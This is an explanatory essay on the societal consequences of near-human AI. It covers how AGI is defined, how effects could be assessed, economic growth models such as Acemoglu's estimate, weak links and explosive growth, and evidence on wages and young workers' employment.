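# The societal consequences of near-human AI, and who should assess them

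## What are near-human AI and societal assessment?

Near-human AI is AI that approaches the ability of a skilled person at most mental tasks. Several companies have said they intend to build something like this, which they usually call artificial general intelligence (AGI). A societal assessment is a study of how the use of a technology will affect jobs, institutions, power and daily life. Its closest predecessor is technology assessment, the practice of advising legislators on the likely effects of a new technology.

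A societal assessment of near-human AI is a factual study of what will probably happen if people use these systems. Whether the consequences are acceptable is a question of values that data alone cannot settle. For example, an economist might estimate how many junior lawyers would lose their jobs to an AI that drafts legal documents. Somebody still has to judge whether cheaper legal advice is worth that loss, and the economist is no more entitled than anyone else to make that judgment.

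### Three kinds of definition

Researchers have not agreed on when AI becomes "human-level". Some define it by what a system can do, some by how it performs in the economy, and some by its effects on society.

*Position*, a 2023 Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues that is better known as "Levels of AGI", rates AI systems by ability. It considers performance (how well a system does a task compared with people) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it can do). An "Emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th, and "Exceptional" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. To be rated as general at a given level, a system must reach that level on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A system that could do the work qualifies even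 if nobody uses it for that work.

The scheme's creators did not list the tasks and declined to set the share of them that a system must pass. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a study of how to judge claims about AGI, adds that no set procedure governs changes to the levels or the choice of benchmarks, which leaves both tied to the laboratory that wrote them. The strength of a claim also depends on the comparison group. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind framework, proposes comparing systems with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school, on ten faculties such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. Beating the median of that sample at reasoning is a weaker claim than matching the median lawyer at law.

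The best-known economic definition comes from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, whose 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues place this high bar at about their Exceptional level. They also object that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear price, and that a system produces economic value only once someone uses it. A law or a cautious profession could therefore delay "AGI" without changing the system itself. METR's *AGI*, a briefing by an organisation that tests AI models, mentions two cruder economic thresholds, $100 billion in profits and 10% growth in world output.

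Definitions by effect ignore how closely AI resembles people. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Readers tend to take the term to mean something milder. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker for which he was writing, later complained that most people misunderstood it, perhaps because of talk of a "4th industrial revolution". Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, tried to reduce the confusion by separating three levels of change. A technology can permanently alter one important domain, as nuclear weapons altered war, spread through the whole economy, as electricity did, or change the character of civilisation, as the industrial revolution did.

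An AI system might do most desk work, such as drafting contracts, reconciling accounts and writing software, about as well as the median professional in each field, but still need a person to set its tasks and check the results. It would be a Competent AGI on the DeepMind scale but not an AGI under OpenAI's charter, which requires a system to be highly autonomous and to outperform people. Nobody could tell from the system alone whether it was transformative, because that depends on what people do with it. Karnofsky pointed out that AI which excelled only at scientific research might transform the world even if it lacked many ordinary human abilities.

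Ability is the most practical of these criteria for examining consequences beforehand, because testers can measure it before release, while no one can confirm a transformation until it has happened.

### Where systems stand in late 2026

Scores on hard academic tests have climbed steeply. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a United Nations body, the best models now answer about 95% of the questions on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, up from 36% in 2023. On Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 questions meant to be hard for general-purpose models, the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites newer feats, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow, hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming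 language in under two weeks. Some of the mathematics consists of candidate results. Models still have weaknesses in factual reliability, long projects and many of the world's languages. Burnell and colleagues also found large gaps in the tests for learning, attention and social cognition, so high scores cover only part of what people do.

Researchers disagree about whether any system counts as AGI, partly over the machines themselves and partly over what the term means. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models already qualified because of their generality. Genewein and colleagues still describe AGI as a future goal.

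### Testing a model and studying its effects

A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do, including dangerous things. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model can write legal briefs. It gives the model fifty case files, asks junior lawyers to write briefs from the same files, and has experienced litigators grade all the briefs without knowing who wrote them. If the graders prefer the model's briefs, the developer has good evidence that the model can write briefs from such files better than those junior lawyers can.

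The fifty case files don't show how the model would affect junior lawyers. Law firms might hire fewer of them, or keep them on to check the model's citations. Cheaper briefs might lead clients to bring more cases, and firms could then need more staff. If firms do stop hiring junior lawyers, they may have no experienced litigators in fifteen years, because people learned the job by drafting briefs. A societal assessment would have to look at hiring plans, court rules, fees, training and how clients respond to lower prices.

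Burnell and colleagues say that cognitive tests cannot replace end-to-end evaluations, in which a system carries out a whole workflow in the setting where people will use it, and that such evaluations can help predict economic effects. Even these evaluations leave some of the effects uncertain. A trial in one law office can show that a task takes half the time, but the partners will decide how to use the time saved, and their competitors' reactions will influence that decision.

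### From technology to economic outcome

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes a chain that runs from technology through access, adoption and diffusion to economic outcomes. The technology determines what is possible. Access, for example through cloud services, determines who can use it. Adoption happens when an organisation builds AI into its work, which takes money, skills, usable data and a willingness to change routines. Diffusion is the uneven spread of AI across firms, sectors and countries, and the economic outcomes follow from that spread.

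The brief-writing model could stall at any of these steps. Its price or client confidentiality rules might prevent a firm from getting access to it. A firm with access might buy licences that its lawyers hardly use. Large city practices could adopt it years before small-town solicitors do. Even if it spread widely, its effect on jobs would depend on whether demand for legal work grew. An assessor who knows the model's exact test scores but guesses at these other factors can only guess at its effect on society.

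There is evidence that AI's effects depend on users' skills and on institutions, as well as on what the system can do. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert for the quality of its pictures but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most people could not write prompts that produced its best work. In India, AI helped screen more than 600,000 people for a diabetic eye disease, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI credits the benefit partly to an existing care network that made sure patients got treatment. The panel also contrasts a fall in relative employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations with near-zero effects in Danish data, and infers that institutions shape the outcome. The inference is plausible, but the comparison is loose because the American figure covers only that age group.

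*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) similarly argues that a general technology changes society broadly only if it also keeps improving, spreads through the economy and leads to complementary inventions. None of this guarantees plenty of time to adjust, because new firms can build themselves around AI from the start, as the panel notes, without waiting for old ones to adapt. The chain also fits economic effects better than misuse, since a criminal who wants help with a cyberattack needs access but none of the later steps.

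### Internal, limited and public deployment

Deployment means putting a model to use, and it usually happens in stages. In internal deployment, the developer's own staff use the model, perhaps to write code or run experiments. In limited deployment, selected customers or partners can also use it. In public deployment, anyone can use it by signing up or, if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), by downloading them.

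A promise to assess a model "before release" is therefore ambiguous, because consequences can begin well before the public has access. A model that speeds up its developer's research brings the next model closer while it is still used only internally, when outsiders know least about it. Even limited use affects people who have never used the model themselves. In 2026 developers withheld from the public models that were unusually good at finding software flaws, and gave them only to selected organisations. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 with the help of advanced models, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. This benefited all Firefox users, who would have been exposed if attackers had got the models first.

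The stages differ in how easily a developer can reverse them. A developer can withdraw a model from its own staff in an afternoon. Withdrawing it from paying customers is harder because some will have built their business on it. Once a developer has published the weights, it cannot recall the copies or see what people do with them.

### Collingridge's dilemma and the evidence dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a general version of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, society can still change its course but does not know enough about the harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, the technology is so embedded in the economy and in people's habits that changing it is slow and expensive.

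Lock-in, the tendency of a widely used technology to make alternatives harder to adopt, makes the second half of the trap worse. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give the mild example of the QWERTY keyboard, patented in 1878 and still the standard. They call a change "practically irreversible" when no group could undo it, even with the will, knowledge and resources. Uptake figures are a poor guide to lock-in. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, but its users can easily stop. A legal system that had dismissed its junior lawyers and rebuilt its procedures around a model would find it harder to go back.

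The evidence dilemma sounds similar to Collingridge's, but action comes too late for a different reason. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* describes it as a problem for policymakers, who need scientific evidence to govern AI well but may lose the chance to act before that evidence is firm. In Collingridge's dilemma the obstacle is entrenchment, which can make a technology hard to control even when a government has all the evidence it needs. By the middle of the twentieth century there was plenty of evidence of what cars did to cities, but the suburbs had already been built. In the evidence dilemma the obstacle is the pace of change. A careful study of how an AI tool affects junior lawyers might need two years of hiring data, and the developer could replace the model several times in those two years. The study would then describe a product that no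 longer existed, even if law firms were free to stop using the tool.

Keeping decisions reversible helps against entrenchment, for example by limiting a release or preserving the skills that a system might displace. Slow evidence calls for quicker measurement. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI considers the evidence dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", and recommends tracking models after release through usage data and incident reports. It also wants developers to give national statistical offices more data. These measures would shorten the wait for evidence about models more than for evidence about society, because some social effects, such as those on the careers of a generation of lawyers, can only be observed as they unfold.

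### What an assessor needs

Many kinds of body could carry out a societal assessment, from a parliamentary office to a developer's own research team. To do it well, a body needs seven things:

- Expertise in how the models work, and equally in the courts, labour markets or schools that the models will enter.
- Access to the model, to the developer's test results and to records of how customers use it. Government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.
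- Independence from anyone who gains or loses by the findings, in money and in the choice of methods. The same panel notes that the companies under evaluation largely design the safety evaluations.
- Breadth: the assessor has to cover politics and daily life as well as jobs, and countries other than the rich ones that supply most of the data.
- Speed, so that findings arrive while the model is still in use and the decision is still open.
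- Authority to demand information and to make the findings count, up to delaying a release.
- Public legitimacy, which means that the people who will live with the outcome have good reason to accept the body's role, including those who dislike its conclusions.

The first five requirements mostly help predict what is likely to happen. Authority and legitimacy matter more when someone has to decide what is acceptable. A body that improves on one requirement often does worse on another. For example, the people with the fullest access to a model work for its developer, which makes them less independent, and a body that consults widely to earn public trust may finish its report after the next model is out.

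## How much faster would economies grow, and how soon?

Average income in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, which doubles it every 35 years. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that electricity, the combustion engine and the computer all arrived in that time without changing the long-run rate. Economists disagree about whether AI will change it. One prominent estimate is that AI would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to annual growth over a decade, while some economists think growth could become ten times faster. Most of the disagreement comes from a few assumptions in otherwise similar models.

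### The economy as a set of tasks

Economists who study automation usually divide production into tasks. A mortgage lender, for example, has to collect documents, check the applicant's income, value the house and explain the terms. People or machines can do each task, and the firm picks whichever costs less. The firm automates a task when machines become cheap enough, or good enough, for it to switch.

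When a firm switches a task from a worker to a machine, it gains very little at first, because the two cost about the same at that point. It gains later, as the machine improves faster than the worker. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate that machines in American industry have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people, each at their own tasks. On their main estimate, if no further tasks had passed to machines after 1950, private business would have lost 87% of its later growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined.

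These figures are less reliable than they look. Nobody kept records of when machines took over each task, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate the dates. When they halve the estimated pace of automation, the gap between machines and people in private business shrinks from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

### Acemoglu's estimate

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, gets the low estimate by multiplying the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect by the average cost saving on those tasks. This follows a version of Hulten's theorem, which relates savings in one part of an economy to the productivity of the whole. If something makes up 5% of output and its cost falls by 10%, the whole economy becomes about 0.5% more productive.

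Acemoglu starts from earlier research suggesting that AI could help with about 20% of tasks, weighted by their economic importance. He assumes that using it would be profitable within ten years for only 23% of those tasks, a figure from a study of computer vision, which leaves 4.6% of the economy. In two experiments, on professional writing and customer support, AI cut labour costs by an average of about 27%. Labour is a little over half of the cost of such tasks, so their total cost falls by about 15%. Multiplying 4.6% by 15% gives a gain of roughly 0.7% over the whole decade. Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because the experiments used tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

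Other economists using similar methods estimate much larger gains. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's inputs and calculated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year. The OECD, a research and policy body for mostly rich countries, has made estimates for the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) summarise these in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* and expect AI to add 0.2 to 0.8 points a year to labour productivity growth in countries such as Italy and Japan. The underlying OECD paper gives a range of 0.4 to 1.3 points for more exposed countries such as the United States and Britain, which have larger finance and technology sectors and use AI more widely.

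The OECD figures are not directly comparable with Acemoglu's because they measure labour productivity, or output per worker or per hour, which also rises when firms buy more equipment. *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points a year for AI's contribution to total factor productivity (TFP) growth in the United States, which is still several times his figure. Adding half a point a year to 2% growth would be a considerable achievement, though few people would call it transformative.

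Several of Acemoglu's assumptions would not hold for near-human AI. Researchers judged which tasks AI could help with based on the language models of 2023, but AI that matched skilled people at most mental tasks would affect far more than 20% of the economy. The 23% figure reflects the cost of building a separate vision system for each job, which matters less if one general model can do many jobs. In the two experiments, AI helped people do the work, and the saving would be larger if AI did the whole task.

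Suppose, then, that AI affected half of all tasks, that using it paid for 80% of those, and that it halved their cost. The same multiplication gives a gain of 20% over ten years, or about 1.8% a year. Growth would nearly double, which is a long way from a tenfold increase even though all three inputs are generous. (Hulten's theorem is also an approximation for small changes, so it becomes unreliable at this size.)

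Acemoglu also leaves out some of the ways AI could affect growth. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that he dismisses faster research in a single sentence, although a modest shift towards research that relies on computing could double productivity growth. That doubling is only a possibility, but he does omit this channel, and people who expect explosive growth rely mainly on it.

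### The case for explosive growth

In an ordinary economy, investment has diminishing returns. A bakery with ten bakers benefits from a second oven and perhaps a third, but not from a fiftieth, because nobody would be free to use it. Workers are the scarce input, and an economy can't simply produce more of them when it gets richer.

If machines could do all the work, this limit would disappear. Output, Y, would depend only on the amount of capital, K (computers, robots, buildings), and how much each unit of it produces, B, so Y = B × K. Suppose this economy matched the figures Jones and Tonetti use for today's economy: capital is worth two and a half years of output, so B is 0.4, the economy invests 20% of its output, and 5% of capital wears out each year. Capital and output would then grow by 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3% a year. If research doubled B to 0.8, growth would rise to 11% a year and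 stay there. In the bakery economy, the same doubling would make everyone richer, but growth would eventually fall back to its old rate.

The same loop could run through research. Ideas seem to get harder to find. In Jones and Tonetti's model, each time the stock of ideas doubles, research spending has to rise eightfold to keep ideas growing at the same pace. The number of human researchers cannot grow that fast for long. If AI did the research, a growing economy could keep buying more of it, the new ideas would raise B, and the larger output would pay for still more research. Mathematically, income can then become infinite at a finite date. In practice, some other limit would have to take over first.

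Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, conclude that AI able to replace human labour broadly could plausibly make economic growth about ten times faster. At 30% a year, an economy would double in under three years. They give three reasons for the acceleration. First, an AI workforce can grow along with the economy, which restores increasing returns to scale. Doubling every input, including workers, more than doubles output because everyone can use the same ideas. Second, that workforce could grow very fast. Third, automating many tasks within a few years would itself cause a large jump in output.

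The argument depends on several conditions holding at once. In 2019, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones gave as their condition for explosive growth that AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. Owners would also have to keep reinvesting the proceeds, and be able to add chips, robots and power stations without costs rising steeply. Governments would have to allow it. Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections and find that none rules out explosive growth, but they advise against high confidence. They are unsure how strictly governments would regulate AI, how fast automation would go, how much superhuman ability would be worth, and whether land, energy and capital would run short.

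### Weak links

With near-human AI, some mental tasks and nearly all physical ones would still need people. Much of the economics of AI is about how much those tasks matter. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986 because rubber seals, called O-rings, had turned brittle in the cold, and the quality of the other parts could not make up for that. The economist Michael Kremer built a theory of production around this idea in 1993, and Jones calls such bottlenecks weak links.

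How much weak links limit total output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If the elasticity is 1 or higher, unlimited amounts of a single task would make total output unlimited. If it is below 1, the scarce tasks limit total output, and that limit gets lower as the elasticity approaches zero.

Take an economy in which desk work and hands-on work each account for half of output, with an elasticity of 0.5. Call the amount of desk work D and the amount of hands-on work H, and set both to 1. The standard formula for output is then

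Y = 1 / (0.5/D + 0.5/H),

which also equals 1. Now let AI make desk work free and unlimited. The term 0.5/D falls to zero, and output becomes 1 / 0.5, or 2. Infinite productivity in half of the economy has merely doubled output.

This assumes that the former desk workers do nothing. If they all move to hands-on work and do it as well as the people already there, H rises to 2 and output quadruples. But an accountant would need time to train as an electrician, as well as tools and a van, so in a real economy the increase would start closer to a doubling and slowly approach a quadrupling.

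In general, if workers stay where they are, output is multiplied by (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)), where s is the tasks' share of output and σ is the elasticity. If workers move, output is multiplied by (1/(1−β))^(1/(1−σ)), where β is the share of tasks that AI has taken over. The table shows how much output would rise if workers stayed where they are. The top two rows come from Jones and Tonetti, and the bottom row applies their formula to the example above.

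| Tasks that become free and unlimited | Elasticity 0.25 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of output) | 0.7% | 2% | 6% |
| Cognitive labour (a third of output) | 14% | 50% | 238% |
| Half of output | 26% | 100% | 700% |

A lot depends on the elasticity between tasks, but economists have only indirect evidence for it. Most studies instead measure how easily capital replaces labour. The preferred estimate in one survey of that research is about 0.3, and some recent papers find between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower still, because these figures also include firms switching tasks from people to machines. They point out that a chip now holds about 50 million times more transistors than in the 1970s, yet the share of business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. As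 computing became cheap and abundant, spending shifted to things that are still scarce.

Jones's own illustrations use low values. In one calculation, AI replaces half of all economic inputs and raises GDP by only 19%, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that published his essay.

### How slow is slow?

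Jones and Tonetti also simulate what happens as AI takes over more tasks, including those in research. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth rises gradually, reaching only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. If machines everywhere start improving as fast as computers have, growth is close to 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The paper is preliminary, and its numbers are still changing. After the March 2026 version, Jones gave a talk in May with slides that showed growth in the fast case reaching 13%.

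Each simulation has three versions: one where every task is eventually automated, one where a few tasks never are, and one in between. In the slow simulation, the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, although one ends in explosive growth and another in growth of about 0.5% a year. A government relying on growth statistics could therefore take several generations to learn which path its economy was on.

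*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post by Bayesian Investor responding to Jones, argues that low elasticity holds growth down only while slowly improving humans do the scarce tasks. Once robots do them, these weak links would improve as fast as everything else, and energy or materials would become the limit. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match people at general physical work around 2030 and the economy to be growing by at least 30% a year by 2040. He also notes that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI.

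Jones and Tonetti would accept the logic, since growth explodes in their model too once the last weak links disappear. The dispute is about how soon robots can do the remaining work. Jones and Tonetti list comforting a dementia patient through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class as work that people seem likely to do for several decades. Bayesian Investor thinks AI will beat people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth needs, largely because scores on benchmarks of cognitive skill have risen so fast. That is a big leap, because progress at desk work is only weak evidence about wiring an old house, and self-driving cars are still spreading more than twenty years after the robot car races of 2005.

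Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes their disagreement largely to weak links. This fits what Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*: experts disagree more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how fast AI will progress.

### How fast can AI spread?

All of these models describe what happens once firms use AI. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that adoption will take decades. It distinguishes between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. Invention can be very fast, but the later steps move only as fast as human institutions change. Hospitals, banks and courts adopt new systems cautiously because mistakes there can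 cause serious harm, and much of what workers know isn't written down for a model to learn from.

Electricity is the usual precedent. In testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, Rinehart (2026) cites the historian Paul David, who called factory electrification "a long-delayed and far from automatic business". Power stations opened in the 1880s, but the transition was not complete until the 1940s. Many early factory owners replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. The large gains came only after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work.

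Critics of this view reply that AI is spreading much faster than electricity did. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found in a survey that about 40% of American adults were using generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared. This was faster than the early spread of the personal computer or the internet. People could use the software over connections they already had, without the rewiring that electricity required. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such surveys count anyone who uses AI, however little. In the same survey, generative AI use accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of all working hours.

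The two have since qualified their thesis. They explained that "normal" did not mean trivial or predictable, since electricity was neither. In November 2025 they published a joint essay with several people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely rapid progress. Both groups agreed that a strong form of AGI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. This is an important concession because it limits the decades-long timetable to AI that still has serious gaps. It leaves open how quickly firms would adopt a system that could learn a job much as a new employee does.

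### Evidence from software

Programming is a good place to look for early effects because programmers took up AI quickly, their work is digital, and they can test whether the result runs. The dataset *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) covers 160,000 developers and more than 30 million "commits", which are saved changes to a program. Researchers trained a classifier to detect Python functions written by AI. They estimate that AI writes about 29% of Python functions in the United States, but that this has raised the quarterly output of code by only 3.6%.

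Newer tools seem to have much larger effects. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with data on their use of AI. They matched developers who adopted a tool with similar ones who hadn't, and compared their activity before and after. Autocomplete, which suggests the next few lines, raised the number of commits by 40%. Adding interactive agents, which write code in conversation with the programmer, brought the cumulative increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents, which work alone for longer stretches, brought it to 180%.

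Much of this did not reach customers. Releases of finished software rose by only about 30%. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps rose moderately and total usage did not rise. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, close to the values that Jones and Tonetti use. People still have to decide what to build, review the code and answer for it when it fails, and AI has not yet reduced the time these tasks take.

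Weak links are probably part of the explanation, but other things could produce the same pattern. Developers may save their work in smaller pieces when an agent writes it, which would inflate the number of commits. Releases may lag behind code, so some of the gain could arrive later. Usage may be flat because people have only so many hours to use apps, however much programmers produce. An elasticity measured with today's tools could change once AI takes over reviewing and testing. Still, this is the most direct evidence so far, and it is evidence against assuming that three times as much code means three times as much software.

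Measured growth will probably be a late and incomplete signal of AI's importance. Conversable Economist notes that AI-assisted research might give people several more decades of healthy life, which could matter more to them than any effect on GDP. Jones argues that weak links delay AI's benefits, because nearly every link has to improve, but may bring its dangers forward, because breaking a single link can cause great harm. For example, someone who used a model with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system could do serious damage years before that model visibly affected growth.

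## What would happen to jobs, wages and the ownership of wealth?

When a mortgage lender buys software that checks applicants' incomes, the staff who used to check them lose that part of their work. The software also makes each mortgage cheaper to issue, so the lender may sell more of them and need more people to value houses and explain the terms. It may also create new work, such as auditing the software's decisions. Over the past two centuries, growing demand and new kinds of work have more than made up for the jobs lost to machines, although many of the people who lost those jobs never shared in the gains.

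Near-human AI might prevent displaced workers from moving into new kinds of jobs. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide jobs into elementary mental operations and argue that new jobs only recombine old operations. Prompt engineering, or writing instructions for AI models, consists of deciding what result to aim for, writing a request, reading the answer and judging whether to try again, all of which people did long before language models existed. A machine that could do every elementary operation could therefore do any new job as soon as someone invented it. The argument is weaker for AI that still lacks some of the operations, because new jobs could emerge that require them. With near-human AI, many of those gaps would be in physical work.

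### A race between automation and investment

In Korinek and Suh's model, automation crowds workers into the tasks that machines can't yet do, which pushes wages down. But investment supplies more machines for the automated tasks, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable and pushes wages up.

A small version of the model shows how the two forces interact. Suppose that there are three machines for every worker, that a machine does as much as a person at any task it can do at all, and that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, as in the earlier example of desk work and hands-on work. If machines can do a share *a* of all tasks and there are M machines per worker, output per worker is

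Y = 1 / (a²/M + (1−a)²).

The wage is what one more worker would add to total output. (The formula holds only while people stick to the tasks that machines can't do. Once there are too many people for those tasks, some of them do automated work too, a worker becomes interchangeable with a machine, and output per worker is simply M + 1.)

| Tasks machines can do | Machines per worker | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share |
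|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Half | 3 | 3 | 2.25 | 75% |
| Three quarters | 3 | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| Three quarters | 9 | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| Three quarters | 99 | 14.7 | 13.4 | 92% |
| All | 9 | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| All | 99 | 100 | 1 | 1% |

With three machines per worker, the wage more than doubles while machines take over the first half of the tasks. It then falls back to its starting level by the time machines can do three quarters of them, even though output is still rising. More investment can reverse the fall, and the wage reaches 4 with nine machines per worker. But once machines can do everything, the wage stays at 1 however many machines there are. The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital, then shrinks towards zero.

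Korinek and Suh simulate four paths for a whole economy:

- Under business as usual, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year and never finish. Output and wages rise forever, at about the pace of the past century.
- In the baseline AGI scenario, machines can do everything within 20 years, and wages collapse as the economy approaches that point.
- In the aggressive AGI scenario, the same thing happens within five years.
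- In a mixed scenario, AI automates a large batch of tasks soon, perhaps most desk jobs, but a long tail of harder tasks remains. Wages collapse at first and recover once investment has caught up.

In the AGI scenarios, wages collapse even though the economy grows up to ten times faster than under business as usual. The mixed scenario is the closest to near-human AI, and how bad it would be depends largely on how many years the recovery takes.

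The timetables of 5 and 20 years come from a 2023 guess by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. The simulations show what would follow if he were right, but they are not evidence that he is. The basic model also assumes that all workers are alike and leaves out the time they need to retrain. When Korinek and Suh let skills differ in the model, a shrinking group of superstars earns ever more while automation devalues most people's work. Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) adds that wages can fall even if machines never take over every task, provided that automation is fast enough. He concludes that governments need policies they can adapt as the path of AI becomes clearer.

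### Computing costs as a ceiling on wages

An employer has no reason to pay a person more than a machine would cost to do the same work. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) builds a theory of wages on this idea. (Restrepo sits on the Economic Advisory Council of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.) In his model, AI can in principle do any job given enough computing power, so a person's wage can't exceed the price of the computing power needed to do their work.

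Suppose the computing needed to replace an hour of a tax adviser's work costs $100, and this cost halves every year. The ceiling on the adviser's hourly rate would fall to $50 after one year, $25 after two and $12.50 after three. An adviser who charges $40 an hour would be unaffected in the first year, but by the end of the second she would have to accept $25 or lose the work. Pay can also be below the ceiling, and many people earn far less than their replacement would cost.

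In Restrepo's model, the ceiling on wages stops falling before it reaches zero. Computing always has other valuable uses, so its price eventually settles at a positive level, and a person whose work saves some of it is still worth paying. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Energy supply and science are probably bottlenecks, while live performance and hospitality may be supplementary. Machines eventually do every type of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but only because they do it for less than the computing would cost.

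Labour's share of income then falls towards zero as computing expands. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers together now perform about 10^21, or the equivalent of a thousand to a hundred thousand brains. That is still far less than the combined capacity of eight billion people. But he also cites an estimate that computing could eventually reach 10^54 operations a second, at which point human work would be a negligible part of the economy.

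A tiny share of a much larger economy can still be a decent income. If the economy grows from 100 to 7,000 and total wages rise from 60 to 70, workers are better off even though their share drops from 60% to 1%. Restrepo proves that total wages can't fall below their level before AGI if computing and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they produced before, so if they choose to work in the wider economy, they must earn at least as much there.

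The guarantee covers only total wages, so particular professions can still lose badly. It also compares the AGI economy with one that has no computing. In the table above, the wage under full automation is the same as with no automation, consistent with Restrepo's result, but less than half of the 2.25 that workers earned when machines did half the tasks. Workers today already benefit from a great deal of automation, so their wages could fall further than the proof suggests.

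Land and energy are also scarce, and people in a zone without AGI would have to bid against data centres for them. Restrepo accepts that his proof fails in this case, but thinks the damage would be limited because AI would help to expand the supply of energy and other inputs. He also shows that the total of wages and income from land would still rise, though workers who own no land could still be worse off.

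Wages also depend on how the economy reaches AGI. If computing power is the limiting factor, firms automate gradually and total wages rise along the way. If computing power is plentiful and the obstacle is knowing how to automate a task, wages can drop suddenly when somebody works it out. People whose skills include the last tasks that machines can't do may earn a large premium until AI can do those too, so rising pay in a profession is poor evidence that it is safe from automation.

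### Young workers since ChatGPT

The most detailed American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of their work language models could affect, and compared how employment changed in each group after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

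Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. There is no comparable gap among older workers, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, so there is no sign of mass job losses.

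Firms produced this gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them, and base pay hardly changed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on how people use Claude, and found that young workers fell behind in occupations where users mostly hand whole tasks to the model, but not in those where users mostly work with it. One explanation is that AI can more easily replace the textbook knowledge graduates bring to a first job than the judgment people gain with experience.

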